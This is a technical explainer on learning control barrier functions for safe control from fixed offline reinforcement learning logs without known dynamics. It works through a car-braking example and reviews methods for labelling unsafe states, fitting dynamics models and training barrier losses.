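# Learning barrier functions from offline reinforcement learning datasets without a known dynamics model

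## What is a barrier function, and what does a fixed dataset leave out?

A barrier function is used to keep a controlled system, such as a car or a robot arm, out of dangerous states. It assigns each state a number that is at least zero on a chosen safe set and negative outside it. If a controller never lets that number fall faster than a certain rate, and the permitted rate shrinks to zero at the edge of the set, the system stays in the set. Checking the rate normally requires the system's equations of motion. Some research in offline reinforcement learning tries to build barrier functions without these equations, from a fixed record of what earlier controllers did and what happened next.

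### Staying inside a set

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo showed that a system stays in a set exactly when its motion does not point outwards at any point on the set's edge. In the 2000s, researchers verifying hybrid systems, which combine smooth motion with sudden switches, arrived at much the same condition and called their functions barrier certificates. They took the word "barrier" from optimization, where a penalty term keeps a solver away from undesirable regions.

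A state can satisfy a constraint now and still be unsafe. Let x be the state and ℓ(x) a constraint function that is negative exactly when x violates the constraint. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe set as a set of constraint-satisfying states from each of which some sequence of actions keeps the system in the set forever. A car heading at motorway speed for a wall one metre away has not crashed yet, but its state belongs to no safe set because it cannot avoid the crash. A state is viable if some policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) avoids every future violation from there, and the viable states together form the largest safe set. Under a given controller, a set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it.

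A barrier function B turns this statement about whole trajectories into an inequality that a controller can check on the spot, the invariance condition:

dB/dt + κ(B) ≥ 0

Here κ is a strictly increasing function with κ(0) = 0, and the simplest choice is a positive constant times B. B may drop quickly deep inside the safe set but only slowly near the edge. At the edge itself, where B = 0, it must not drop at all, which is Nagumo's condition. Some earlier versions required that B never drop, which Ames and colleagues consider stronger than necessary. Under that requirement, if B were the distance to a wall, a car could never drive towards the wall.

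A control barrier function (CBF) is a barrier function for which every state in its domain has at least one action that satisfies the invariance condition and is within the system's physical limits, such as those of its brakes and motors. Given a CBF, any controller that satisfies the condition throughout the safe set makes that set forward invariant, provided the controller is Lipschitz continuous, which rules out jumps in its output as the state changes, and the gradient of B is nonzero at the edge of the set.

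Recorded data come in time steps, and for them there is a discrete-time version, with x' as the next state:

B(x') ≥ (1 − α)B(x), where 0 < α ≤ 1

After k steps, B is at least (1 − α)ᵏ times its starting value. This lower bound decays exponentially, as *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) notes, but it never turns negative. A small α keeps the system well away from the edge of the safe set, according to *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), while α = 1 requires only that the next state be in the set. The condition applies only at the sampled instants, and Wang and colleagues say the time between them needs attention in practice.

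### Where the equations of motion come in

Most of this literature assumes control-affine dynamics:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

The drift f describes how the state moves when the input u is zero, and g describes how the input pushes it. By the chain rule, the rate of change of B is then ∇B(x)·f(x) + ∇B(x)·g(x)u, where ∇B is the gradient of B. Control theorists write the two pieces as L_f B and L_g B and call them Lie derivatives. The invariance condition becomes

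L_f B(x) + L_g B(x)u + κ(B(x)) ≥ 0

which, at any given state, is a straight-line inequality in u.

This makes a safety filter fast to compute. Another controller, perhaps a learned policy that doesn't account for safety, proposes an action, and the filter finds the closest action, in squared distance, that satisfies the inequality. If the proposal already satisfies it, the filter doesn't change it. Minimizing a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program (QP), which computers solve very fast. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) mentions QP-based controllers running 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars. The discrete-time version is less convenient because the filter has to predict x' for each candidate action, and the resulting problem is in general no longer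 a QP, or even convex.

The constraint contains both f and g, so whoever runs the filter has to supply them. *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2019) notes that the filter's guarantee therefore depends on strong assumptions about the model's accuracy.

### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is at distance d from a wall and approaching it at speed v. The only input is the brake, u, which ranges from 0 (coasting) to 1 (fully applied), and the true maximum deceleration is 6 m/s². The state is (d, v). Distance shrinks at rate v and speed shrinks at rate 6u, so f = (−v, 0) and g = (0, −6). The constraint function is ℓ = d.

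The obvious candidate, B = d, fails because its rate of change, −v, does not depend on the brake input u. With κ(B) equal to B per second, the invariance condition is −v + d ≥ 0, and the choice of u does not affect whether it holds. Ames and colleagues note more generally that when the first derivative of a barrier does not contain the input, the set of permitted actions is either every action or none.

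What works is B = d − v²/12. A car that brakes fully from speed v covers v²/(2 × 6) metres before it stops, so B is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. At 20 m/s the stop takes 33.3 m. The gradient of B is (1, −v/6), which gives L_f B = −v and L_g B = v, and so

dB/dt = −v + vu = −v(1 − u)

The formula for B now includes the brake. Full braking holds B constant, so every state with B ≥ 0 has at least one action that satisfies the condition, and B is a CBF on its safe set. With the same κ as before, the condition becomes u ≥ 1 − B/v. At 20 m/s, it gives the following results.

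| Distance to wall | B = d − v²/12 | Brake required | Allowed if B = d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 | none | every action |
| 50 m | 16.7 | at least 0.17 | every action |
| 40 m | 6.7 | at least 0.67 | every action |
| 33.3 m | 0 | full | every action |
| 25 m | −8.3 | no action suffices | every action |

The last row shows why plain distance, d, fails as a barrier. At 25 m the car will hit the wall at 10 m/s even under full braking, yet a filter built on d would let the driver coast. With the better barrier, the filter raises a proposed brake of 0.2 to 0.67 at 40 m and leaves any proposed action unchanged at 60 m.

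The discrete-time condition behaves much the same way. With steps of 0.1 seconds and α = 0.1, a car at 50 m and 20 m/s must have a B of at least 15.0 at the next step. Coasting fails because it gives a B of 14.7, but a brake of 0.17 is just enough to meet the condition.

The formula d − v²/12 comes from a method in the 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues: choose an evasive manoeuvre, follow it forward from each state, and let B be the smallest margin along the way. Here the manoeuvre is full braking and the margin is distance. The 2016 lane-keeping barrier has the same form, with the margin to the lane limit in place of d and the maximum sideways acceleration in place of 6. One could also keep d and differentiate it twice, since its second derivative, 6u, contains the input. The survey develops this idea as the exponential CBF. Input limits cause problems for this approach, though. The 2016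 paper warns that its own construction for such constraints may fail when the input is bounded, and it does not resolve that case.

The number 6 appears in both g and the barrier, where it is doubled. Someone who does not know how hard the car can brake therefore cannot write down the barrier or the filter that depends on it.

### What the log contains

Suppose nobody has the equations, but there is a log of the system's past behaviour. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes this setting, in which the learner receives a static set of transitions and has to produce a policy that works on the real system without trying anything out first. For safety problems, each entry has five parts: state, action, next state, reward and cost. One entry for the car might record a distance of 50 m and a speed of 20 m/s, a brake of 0.2, a next state of 48.0 m and 19.9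 m/s, some reward for progress, and a cost of 0 because the car hit nothing. The policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the log is called the behaviour policy, and the learner may not know what it was.

Taylor and colleagues ran a controller on a two-wheeled Segway, used the results to correct their model, then ran the improved controller and repeated the cycle. This isn't possible with a fixed dataset, so any gaps in the data remain.

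If the log comes from a driver who never applies the brake beyond 0.3, deceleration never exceeds 1.8 m/s², so every stop from 20 m/s starts at least 111 m from the wall. Full braking is out-of-distribution, meaning that the log does not contain it. A neural network trained on this log will still return a prediction for u = 1, but the prediction may be far too high or far too low because there is no entry to correct it. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same point about learned values in general, which can be arbitrarily wrong at actions far from the data.

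Such errors don't average out, because learning to control involves searching for the best action. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions about actions that nobody took, and they name maximization as one source of the mismatch between training data and later use. The definition of a CBF also involves a search, because it requires that *some* action satisfy the condition. A learner that scans all brake settings for the one with the best predicted outcome will tend to pick a setting whose outcome the network overrates, and then conclude that a doomed state is safe.

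The learner could instead trust only the logged actions. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, point out that this produces a barrier for the behaviour policy, typically with a smaller safe set than the system allows. If the gentle driver always stops with a brake of exactly 0.3, that barrier is d − v²/3.6, which requires 111 m when 33 m would be enough. It is safe but too conservative for most city streets. Much of the technical work in this field is about finding a middle ground between these two errors.

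A fixed dataset leaves out states as well as actions. A safety filter changes what the system does, so it takes the system to states that the behaviour policy rarely or never visited. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) centres its method on this difficulty. Levine and colleagues reproduce a result that shows how much damage this can do in the simpler task of imitation. Suppose that every logged state is labelled with the correct action, and that a policy trained on these labels errs with probability ε on states like those in the log. Over H steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake leads to an unfamiliar state, where the error rate no longer applies and more mistakes follow. If the learner can gather fresh data under its own policy, the bound grows only as Hε. For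 a hundred steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two terms are 10 and 0.1.

### A budget on average cost

Offline reinforcement learning usually handles safety with a cost critic rather than a barrier function. A cost critic is an estimate, learned from the costs recorded in the log, of the expected sum of future costs under a policy. It satisfies the same kind of recursion as an ordinary value function, in which the expected cost from a state and action is the immediate cost plus the (usually discounted) expected cost from the next state. Logged transitions are enough to train it, so the learner doesn't need f or g. In the standard problem, as Tabbara and Sibai describe it, the learner maximizes expected reward while keeping expected cost below a threshold and staying close to the behaviour policy.

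A limit on average cost permits violations. If hitting the wall has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05 per drive, a policy that crashes on one drive in twenty stays within it. In theory, a budget of zero would rule out violations, since costs cannot be negative and their average is zero only if violations have probability zero. In practice, a learned average is never exactly zero, and a small one still allows a rare disaster. Tayal and colleagues consider such constraints insufficient when a single violation is unacceptable. A budget may still be what the designer wants for tyre wear or seconds spent slightly above a speed limit.

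The barrier condition applies at every step, so good behaviour on nineteen drives can't offset a violation on another. A barrier is also less tied to a particular policy, because a filter built on it can correct actions proposed by any controller, whereas a cost critic estimates what will happen if one given policy stays in charge. But this stricter guarantee holds only if B is a CBF for the true system and the filter evaluates the condition correctly. With a learned barrier, both requirements can fail, and violations can then still occur.

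### Three meanings of "without a known dynamics model"

Authors who announce that they work without known dynamics may mean quite different things, and the differences decide where errors can enter.

Some methods fit a dynamics model to the dataset and use it to train the barrier. When the dynamics are not available, Tabbara and Sibai train neural networks for f and g on the recorded transitions, then use these estimates both in the barrier's training loss and in the QP when the system runs.

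Other methods use a dynamics model only at run time. Tayal and colleagues train their barrier by a recursion over recorded states and next states, without f or g. The QP still needs L_f B and L_g B, so the controller needs a model when it runs. Errors in a fitted model therefore can't distort the barrier, but they can still make the filter choose the wrong action.

A barrier function can also work without a dynamics model, but only if it depends on the action as well as the state. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the condition on an ordinary barrier concerns the next state, so testing a candidate action requires the dynamics or an estimate of them. The paper instead learns a state-action barrier, whose sign shows whether the action keeps the system in the safe set. For the car, it would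 take 40 m, 20 m/s and a brake of 0.2 and return a negative number, without predicting where the car goes next. However, a model-free method need not work offline. The paper assumes that transitions can be obtained by simulation or experiment, and it allows random or grid-based sampling of states and actions, which would put full braking in the data from the start.

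## How does the learner know which logged states are unsafe?

A learner needs examples of unsafe states to fit a barrier, and a log may contain few of them. Each entry includes a cost, but this is often just 1 if the car hit something during that step and 0 otherwise. A barrier has to separate viable states from all others, including those where the cost is still 0 but a collision is already unavoidable.

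### Distances and flags

The most useful safety information a log can contain is the value of the constraint function ℓ at each state. For a speed limit, ℓ is the limit minus the speed. For a round obstacle, ℓ is the distance to the obstacle's centre minus its radius. In both cases, ℓ decreases as the system gets closer to violating the constraint. An engineer can often compute ℓ after the data has been collected, if the log includes the speed or position and the engineer knows the limit or radius.

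A cost discards most of the information in the constraint function ℓ, which is positive in safe states. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual relation, c = max(−ℓ, 0). Under a speed limit of 25 m/s, cars travelling at 24.9 m/s and 5 m/s both have a cost of 0. A 0/1 cost also doesn't record how bad a violation was. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this binary form because a continuous constraint function is often unavailable in practice.

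Using 0/1 costs instead of ℓ loses the most information when the dataset contains no failures. Suppose the car never came closer than 5 m to the wall in any logged drive. The values of ℓ still fall as low as 5, so a learner can extrapolate to where they would reach zero. With 0/1 costs, every entry is 0, as it would be if there were no wall.

Even when the log contains violations, costs don't mark the boundary between safe and unsafe states precisely. In theory, a state is viable if the lowest achievable sum of future costs from it is zero. A learned sum is almost never exactly zero, so someone has to choose a threshold. Values built from ℓ can be positive or negative, and their sign marks the boundary without a threshold. Zheng and colleagues tested the difference on eight simulated robot tasks by replacing the ℓ-based value in their method, FISOR, with a cost-based one. Average reward,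 on a scale set by the worst and best returns in the data, fell from 0.39 to −0.03. Average normalized cost (episode cost divided by the allowed budget) rose from 0.10 to 1.12, mostly because of two tasks. The labels may not account for all of this, since the ℓ-based value also depends on the worst moment of a trajectory rather than a sum over it.

### Safe now, but already doomed

Even an exact distance measures only the current gap, so it doesn't show whether a crash is already unavoidable. The car at 25 m and 20 m/s can no longer stop in time, but it still has ℓ = 25 and a cost of 0. Even under full braking, it hits the wall 1.7 seconds later, so with steps of 0.1 seconds the log contains about sixteen entries with a cost of 0 before the first 1. A learner that takes a cost of 0 to mean "safe" mislabels all of them, and they lie near the boundary, where the barrier's accuracy matters most.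 The mislabelled strip in front of the wall is as deep as the braking distance, which is 33 m at 20 m/s and 0.3 m at 2 m/s.

Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, measured how often a state that is not in collision is still unsafe, using a simulated small-scale racing car. They drew 12,000 states around an obstacle and simulated 22 emergency manoeuvres from each, mostly combinations of braking and steering. A state counted as safe if at least one manoeuvre kept the car clear for 1.5 seconds. Of the states that were not in collision, 2.6% were unsafe. The share was 0.34% at speeds below 1 m/s and 4.37% above 4 m/s. With only one manoeuvre, 6.5% of the states appeared unsafe, because the test missed other ways to avoid the obstacle.

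This is a good way to label states if the simulator is accurate. Vamsi and colleagues fitted theirs to data they collected by applying random inputs across the full range of the actuators. A log of ordinary driving contains no comparable data, so simulating an emergency stop from the gentle driver's log would be guesswork.

A simpler fix is to mark the last few states before each crash as unsafe, but no fixed number of states works for every crash. A car coasting into the wall at speed v can no longer avoid the crash once it is v/12 seconds from impact, which is 1.7 seconds at 20 m/s and 0.4 seconds at 5 m/s. Marking the last ten steps would leave about six unrecoverable states labelled safe at 20 m/s and label about six recoverable states unsafe at 5 m/s.

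### Spreading a few labels

*Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) labels states from collision-free drives as safe and the collision as unsafe. The nine states before the collision start unlabelled, and their labels are worked out during training.

The method trains three networks together: the barrier B, an actor, and a rejection model. The actor looks for the action that leads to the highest value of B at the next state. The rejection model checks whether a state resembles the training data. It consists of two classifiers with different thresholds, and if they disagree about a state, the method treats that state as out-of-distribution.

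After an initial phase on labelled data alone, the algorithm begins to label the remaining states. For each one, the actor proposes an action and the robot's equations of motion give the next state. If B is positive at that next state and the rejection model accepts it, the algorithm labels the original state safe. Otherwise, it labels the original state unsafe, on the reasoning that if the best action does not reach a familiar safe state, no other action will.

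In a crash, the "unsafe" label should spread backwards from the collision. One step before impact, every action leads to a collision, so that state is labelled unsafe. Once B has become negative there, the state before it is also labelled unsafe if every action from it leads to a state where B is negative. This continues back to a state from which braking or turning still reaches familiar, safe states. The number of states labelled unsafe can therefore vary with how early each crash became unavoidable.

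To prepare for a test on a real robot, Yu and colleagues drove the robot by hand around pedestrians for 40 minutes, including about 25 minutes of deliberate failures. Over 30 runs, their barrier succeeded 93.3% of the time and a standard neural CBF 46.7%. The best of three conventional planners reached 86.7%, two fewer successful runs than the new method. Better labels are probably not the only reason for the large gain over the standard CBF. The standard training loss enforces the derivative condition for every logged action at a safe state, including careless ones, whereas Yu and colleagues enforce it only for the action the actor chooses. The robot never exceeded 0.22 m/s, so it needed very little distance to brake, although a walking pedestrian could still corner it.

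Doomed states among the unlabelled data can cause labelling errors. Until training has carried the effect of a collision back to a doomed state, B may be positive there simply because the state resembles safe ones. The algorithm may then label the preceding state safe as well. The rejection model also trains on the new labels, so the mistake can make it rate the region as more familiar. Yu and colleagues start labelling only after a tenth of the training, which should reduce the risk, but they do not claim a complete guarantee of safety. Their method also needs the robot's equations of motion to compute the next state. Without those equations, a fitted model would have to take their place, adding its own errors.

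There is a blunter way to use familiarity, known as an in-distribution barrier, which treats unfamiliar states themselves as unsafe.

### Inferring the constraint from an expert

Sometimes nobody can write ℓ down. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives the example of tailgating, which is hard to define formally but easy for a good driver to avoid. Inverse constraint learning compares demonstrations from such an expert with the behaviour of a controller that pursues the same task without the constraint. If the controller would cut through a region that the expert goes around, the region is probably forbidden.

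Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, proved that under ideal conditions this procedure recovers all the doomed states, not just those where a violation has already happened. An expert who never crashes also never enters a state from which a crash is inevitable. The demonstrations therefore look the same whether the rule is "don't hit the wall" or "always leave room to stop". With high values meaning safe, the ideal classifier for telling the expert's states from the controller's is

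log(ρ_E(x) / ρ_C(x))

where ρ_E(x) and ρ_C(x) measure how often the expert and the controller visit x. It equals minus infinity wherever the controller goes and the expert never does. The proof requires the controller to visit every state and the expert to visit every viable one. If both did so in the car example, the inferred boundary would be the true braking distance, even if nobody had measured the brakes.

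Yang and Sibai use the idea to train a CBF in repeated rounds. They simulate a reference controller that ignores safety and label the states it visits with their current estimate of the constraint. They train a CBF on these labels and run the controller again with the CBF as a safety filter. They then retrain the constraint estimate to distinguish the filtered trajectories from the expert's. To save time in their main experiments, they replaced the CBF in every round but the last with a search over a grid of actions. For comparison, they also trained a CBF on states with the true labels.

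| Simulated system | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Task success, inferred labels | Task success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car at fixed speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

Inferred labels work nearly as well as true ones on the first three systems, but not on the quadrotor, which has the most state variables. Part of that gap comes from the shortcut of not training a CBF in every round, since doing so reduced quadrotor collisions to 9.3%. Two earlier methods that also learn barriers from demonstrations did far worse, with collision rates of 66% and 75%. However, Yang and Sibai had the true dynamics and could simulate new trajectories. With only a fixed log and no known dynamics, the same procedure would have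 to use a dynamics model fitted to the log.

It also assumes that the expert avoids a region because it is dangerous. If every demonstrator keeps out of the left lane from habit while the reference controller uses it freely, the classifier will mark the lane as unsafe. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that the inferred constraint becomes too conservative if the expert departs from the reference controller inside the safe set. In their point-robot experiment, open space far from the obstacle was marked unsafe because the demonstrations were concentrated around the obstacle. Similarly, the gentle driver's demonstrations would set the boundary at that driver's own long stopping distance. Demonstrations of many different tasks help, because a region avoided in one task may be on the route in another, but they don't correct for a habit that all the demonstrators share.

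These mistakes make the barrier too cautious, but others make it dangerous. If the "expert" sometimes crashes, some doomed states will be labeled safe. The labels also depend on the system that produced them. Qadri and colleagues show that a constraint learned from a sluggish vehicle is too conservative for an agile one. Conversely, a barrier trained directly on labels from a car with strong brakes would accept states that are doomed for a car with weak brakes.

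Some other methods that learn barriers from demonstrations without safety labels also need the expert's recorded actions. The method in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) does not need those actions, but it learns its barrier online, which is impossible with only a fixed log.

### Logs with almost no violations

People who collect robot data usually try to prevent accidents. Xue and colleagues describe an operator who stops the robot whenever it is about to hit something. The trajectory contains no violation, but the robot would have crashed a moment later if the operator had not stopped it. Yu and colleagues treat every state of a collision-free drive as safe, and that rule would mislabel the end of such a trajectory.

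Xue and colleagues' method, PROCO, uses knowledge from outside the log to identify unsafe states. They give a large language model a description of the safety rule and the logged variables, and ask it to write a short program that returns 1 for unsafe states and 0 for safe ones. They ask for a cautious program that also flags states close to a violation. They then check that the program flags all of 100 real violations and between 10% and 30% of the safe log. If it fails, they report the figures to the language model and ask for another version, up to a limit of ten queries.

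In one task, the rule was to stay at least 0.3 m from hazards and not to touch pillars. The first program flagged 2% of the safe data, so the language model widened the margins. The second program flagged 40%. The third and final program used margins of 0.45 m for hazards and 0.6 m for pillars.

PROCO also fits several dynamics models to the log. It uses them to predict one step ahead from logged states, taking the current policy's actions with some added noise. If any of the five best models predicts a state that the program flags, the transition counts as a violation. PROCO keeps only these artificial violations. It also relabels the original log with the program. A recursion over both sets of transitions then marks the doomed states.

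Xue and colleagues tested FISOR with and without PROCO on 17 simulated robot tasks, after removing every violation from the training logs. FISOR alone had an average normalized cost of 10.70 and was safe on none of the tasks. Adding PROCO cut the cost to 0.60 and made 15 of the 17 tasks safe, but it also lowered the average reward from 0.50 to 0.14. Restoring a tenth of the violations to the logs reduced the average cost of FISOR alone only to about 7.

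Each part of PROCO contributes. The average cost was 1.27 without the dynamics models, 1.51 when the prompt did not ask for caution, and 1.45 when the program was not checked against data. Predicting five steps ahead instead of one raised the cost to 4.41. Almost all of that increase came from the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn. PROCO therefore relies on a wide margin around the forbidden states, so that even a short prediction can reach the margin.

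The width of that margin is somewhat arbitrary. The 10–30% target does not depend on how many logged states are actually doomed, so at least a tenth of the states would be labeled unsafe even in a log with very few doomed ones. A margin based only on distance also ignores speed. If the program flags every state within 10 m of the wall, it labels a car parked 5 m away as unsafe and a car approaching at 20 m/s from 25 m away as safe, and the recursion has to correct the second label.

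The log must also contain the variables that the rule refers to. One task limits a walking robot's speed, but the log gives the speed only at the end of each step, and the robot may have moved faster during the step. A program that flagged speeds within 5% of the limit caught 98 of the 100 real violations, and one with a 10% margin caught 99, so the language model widened the margin to 15%. Finding missed violations this way requires a record of real ones.

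## How is a barrier trained with dynamics fitted to the same data?

Once the logged states have safety labels, the most direct way to learn a barrier B is to fit a dynamics model to the log and then train B on the same log, using the model in place of the true dynamics.

### Fitting the dynamics

Two neural networks, f̂ and ĝ, replace the unknown f and g. For a logged state x and action u, they predict the next state as

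x̂' = x + (f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u)Δt

where Δt is the length of a time step. Training minimizes the one-step prediction error, averaged over the log:

L_dyn = average of ‖x' − x̂'‖²

Tayal and colleagues use this loss. A single network that took x and u together might fit the log more closely, but its output could depend on u in any way, so the filter's problem would no longer be a QP. The separate f̂ and ĝ keep the prediction linear in u. This linearity also determines how the model extrapolates. If the brake never exceeds 0.3 in the log, the model predicts the effect of full braking by extending a straight line fitted to gentle braking.

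*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) trains a dynamics model to predict several steps ahead instead of one. Starting from a logged state, the model is applied to the logged actions in order, and the loss penalizes the error at every step. Earlier work found that multi-step training gives more accurate models than one-step training.

If the log consists of camera images, the state itself has to be learned. An encoder network compresses each image into a few numbers, called the latent state, and a decoder network turns these numbers back into an image. Tabbara and Sibai use four numbers for a 64-by-64 colour image. They first train the encoder only to preserve the image's content, then hold it fixed while they fit f̂ and ĝ, so that the latent states do not change while the dynamics model learns to predict them.

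### Three penalties

The training loss for B has one penalty for each property that a barrier needs. With [z]₊ short for max(0, z) and ε for a small positive margin, the penalties are:

L_safe = average over safe states of [ε − B(x)]₊

L_unsafe = average over unsafe states of [ε + B(x)]₊

L_deriv = average over safe logged pairs (x, u) of [ε − ∇B(x)·(f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u) − κ(B(x))]₊

Each penalty is zero when its property holds with margin ε at every sample, and it grows with the size of any violation. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the three.

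Without L_safe, nothing directly keeps B positive where the system operated safely, so the learned safe set could shrink to a fraction of those states or vanish. Without L_unsafe, the constant function B = 1 would be a perfect solution. Its gradient is zero and κ(1) is positive, so it satisfies the derivative condition for every action, and the filter would never intervene.

Without L_deriv, B is only a classifier that separates safe states from unsafe ones, so the distance to the wall, d, could pass as a barrier for the car. Suppose the log contains a car at 8 m and 9 m/s with the brake at 0.9. With κ(B) equal to B per second, the left side of the invariance condition for B = d is −9 + 8 = −1, which L_deriv penalizes. For the correct barrier, d − v²/12, it is −0.9 + 1.25 = 0.35, which L_deriv does not penalize if ε is below 0.35. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*,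 Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) criticize an earlier classifier-based method for this omission, because its training did not ensure that some action could keep the system inside the learned set.

A CBF requires only that some action satisfy the condition, but L_deriv tests the logged action. Robey and colleagues consider this sufficient because a suitable action exists whenever the expert's action passes the test. They therefore advise experts to demonstrate how to move away from danger. Castañeda and colleagues test every logged pair to keep the set of permitted actions as large as the data allow.

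Both arguments assume that the demonstrators were careful. If the driver at 8 m and 9 m/s had braked at only 0.2, the left side for the correct barrier would be −7.2 + 1.25 = −5.95. L_deriv would then penalize the correct barrier heavily for the driver's mistake, and training would distort B so that the careless action counted as acceptable.

The way the samples are averaged also affects whether the loss detects violations. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) starts from a loss that is based on the worst state in each set and is zero only for a valid barrier. Because finding the worst state takes a lot of computation, the paper replaces it with an average over samples and applies max(0, ·) to the average. A large margin at one state can then cancel a violation at another. The penalties above prevent this by applying max(0, ·) to each sample before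 averaging, but they still don't check states between the samples.

### From known dynamics to fitted ones

Robey and colleagues knew the true f and g. Their data were safe demonstrations with no unsafe states, so they treated a thin layer around the region covered by the demonstrations as unsafe and required B to be negative there. They prove that the result is a valid barrier if the demonstrations are dense enough and B is smooth enough.

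The artificial layer makes the learned safe set depend on where the expert went. In a two-dimensional test, the only true constraint was that both coordinates stay at or below 1. The demonstrations circled the origin, and the learned safe set was a ring between radii of about 0.23 and 0.40. The ring's centre counted as unsafe, although it was far from violating the constraint. As a partial remedy, Robey and colleagues propose leaving out the artificial unsafe samples in any region that the system can leave only by passing through the learned safe set.

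*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to imperfect models of the dynamics and the sensors, and tests it on camera images in a driving simulator. The method requires known bounds on the error of each model, which someone with only a logged dataset does not have.

Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, fitted the dynamics and tried to account for the model's errors during training. Their algorithm, CRABS, certifies a particular policy, using a barrier of the form

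B(x) = 1 − ln(1 + exp(n(x) − n(x₀))) − b(x)

where n is a neural network and x₀ is the starting state. The function b is written by hand, and is close to 0 at ordinary safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones. At x₀ the logarithm is ln 2, so B is about 0.31. At any unsafe state, B is negative whatever the network returns. This leaves only the invariance condition to train.

For that condition, CRABS uses a calibrated model, which predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. If a state has B ≥ 0, every next state in its predicted set must also have B ≥ 0. The algorithm keeps a pool of candidate states, moves them towards the worst violations of this rule, and adjusts B to reduce those violations. Unlike an average over logged states, this search can find a rare violation that the log does not contain.

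Luo and Ma had no calibrated model, so they trained several networks on the same data and treated the networks' predictions as the set of possible next states. Their algorithm, CRABS, had no safety violations during training on four pendulum and cart-pole tasks. The methods they compared it with needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on a simple pendulum. However, the four tasks have only two to four state variables, and they report that sufficiently accurate models are much harder to learn in higher dimensions.

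CRABS also works online. It starts from a policy known to be safe, collects new data inside the certified region, refits the dynamics and enlarges the region. With a fixed log, the search for violations would still reach states far from the data, but no new data would correct the model there. Networks trained on the same log can also make the same wrong prediction. Castañeda and colleagues tested a safety filter that rejected actions solely because the models' predictions differed too much. In a simulated navigation task, it reduced the time spent in violation from 46.7% to 42.9% at best.

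Qin, Sun and Fan (2022), in *SABLAS*, used observed next states to correct the model. They trained B together with a controller, which requires two things from the estimate of dB/dt. Its value must be accurate, and training must be able to compute how it changes with the controller's action. The observed next state x' provides the value but not the second part, since nobody can differentiate a black-box system. A fitted model provides both, but the value may be wrong. Qin and colleagues combined the two:

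x̄' = x̂' + detach(x' − x̂')

"Detach" makes the training software treat the quantity in brackets as a constant. The value of x̄' is exactly x', while its derivative with respect to the action comes from the model.

Suppose the model's maximum deceleration for the car is 5 m/s² instead of the true 6. At 20 m/s with the brake at 0.5, it predicts a speed of 19.75 m/s after 0.1 seconds, but the true speed is 19.70. The correction of −0.05 makes the predicted speed exact. The model still underestimates the effect of braking harder, but it correctly predicts that braking harder lowers the speed, which is usually enough for the controller to improve.

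Qin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone flying among 1,024 others and a ship among 32 others. It eliminated nearly all the time that a controller without safety training spent in danger, and it used about a tenth as many samples as the reinforcement learning methods they compared it with. The drone's model was only a linear fit to 10,000 samples. When they increased the model's error, the corrected version remained safer than one that relied on the model alone.

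This correction is not available for most actions in an offline setting. Qin and colleagues run the system with each updated controller, so they observe the result of the action the controller takes. A log shows only the result of the logged action, so it can't be used to correct the fitted model's prediction for any other action.

### Treating unlikely actions as dangerous

Castañeda and colleagues designed their in-distribution barrier for a fixed log that contains only safe demonstrations. Like Robey and colleagues, they have to create unsafe examples, but they use actions instead of a layer around the data. They first train a behaviour cloning model to estimate how likely the demonstrator was to take each action in a given state. At each logged state, they draw random actions and keep those whose estimated probability density is below a threshold p. They use the fitted dynamics model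 to predict the state one step after each of these actions, and label that state unsafe. They then train the barrier with the three standard penalties.

They tested the method on images from two simulations. In one, a robot had to avoid a square obstacle and stay inside a room. In the other, a car drove along a corridor with four right-angle turns, while the controller being filtered only output commands to go straight ahead. The table shows the percentage of time spent in violation. It also includes results for a simpler filter, at its strictest setting, that rejects unlikely actions directly.

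| Filter | Robot in a room | Car in a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| Reject unlikely actions | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| In-distribution barrier | 0.3% | 1.6% |

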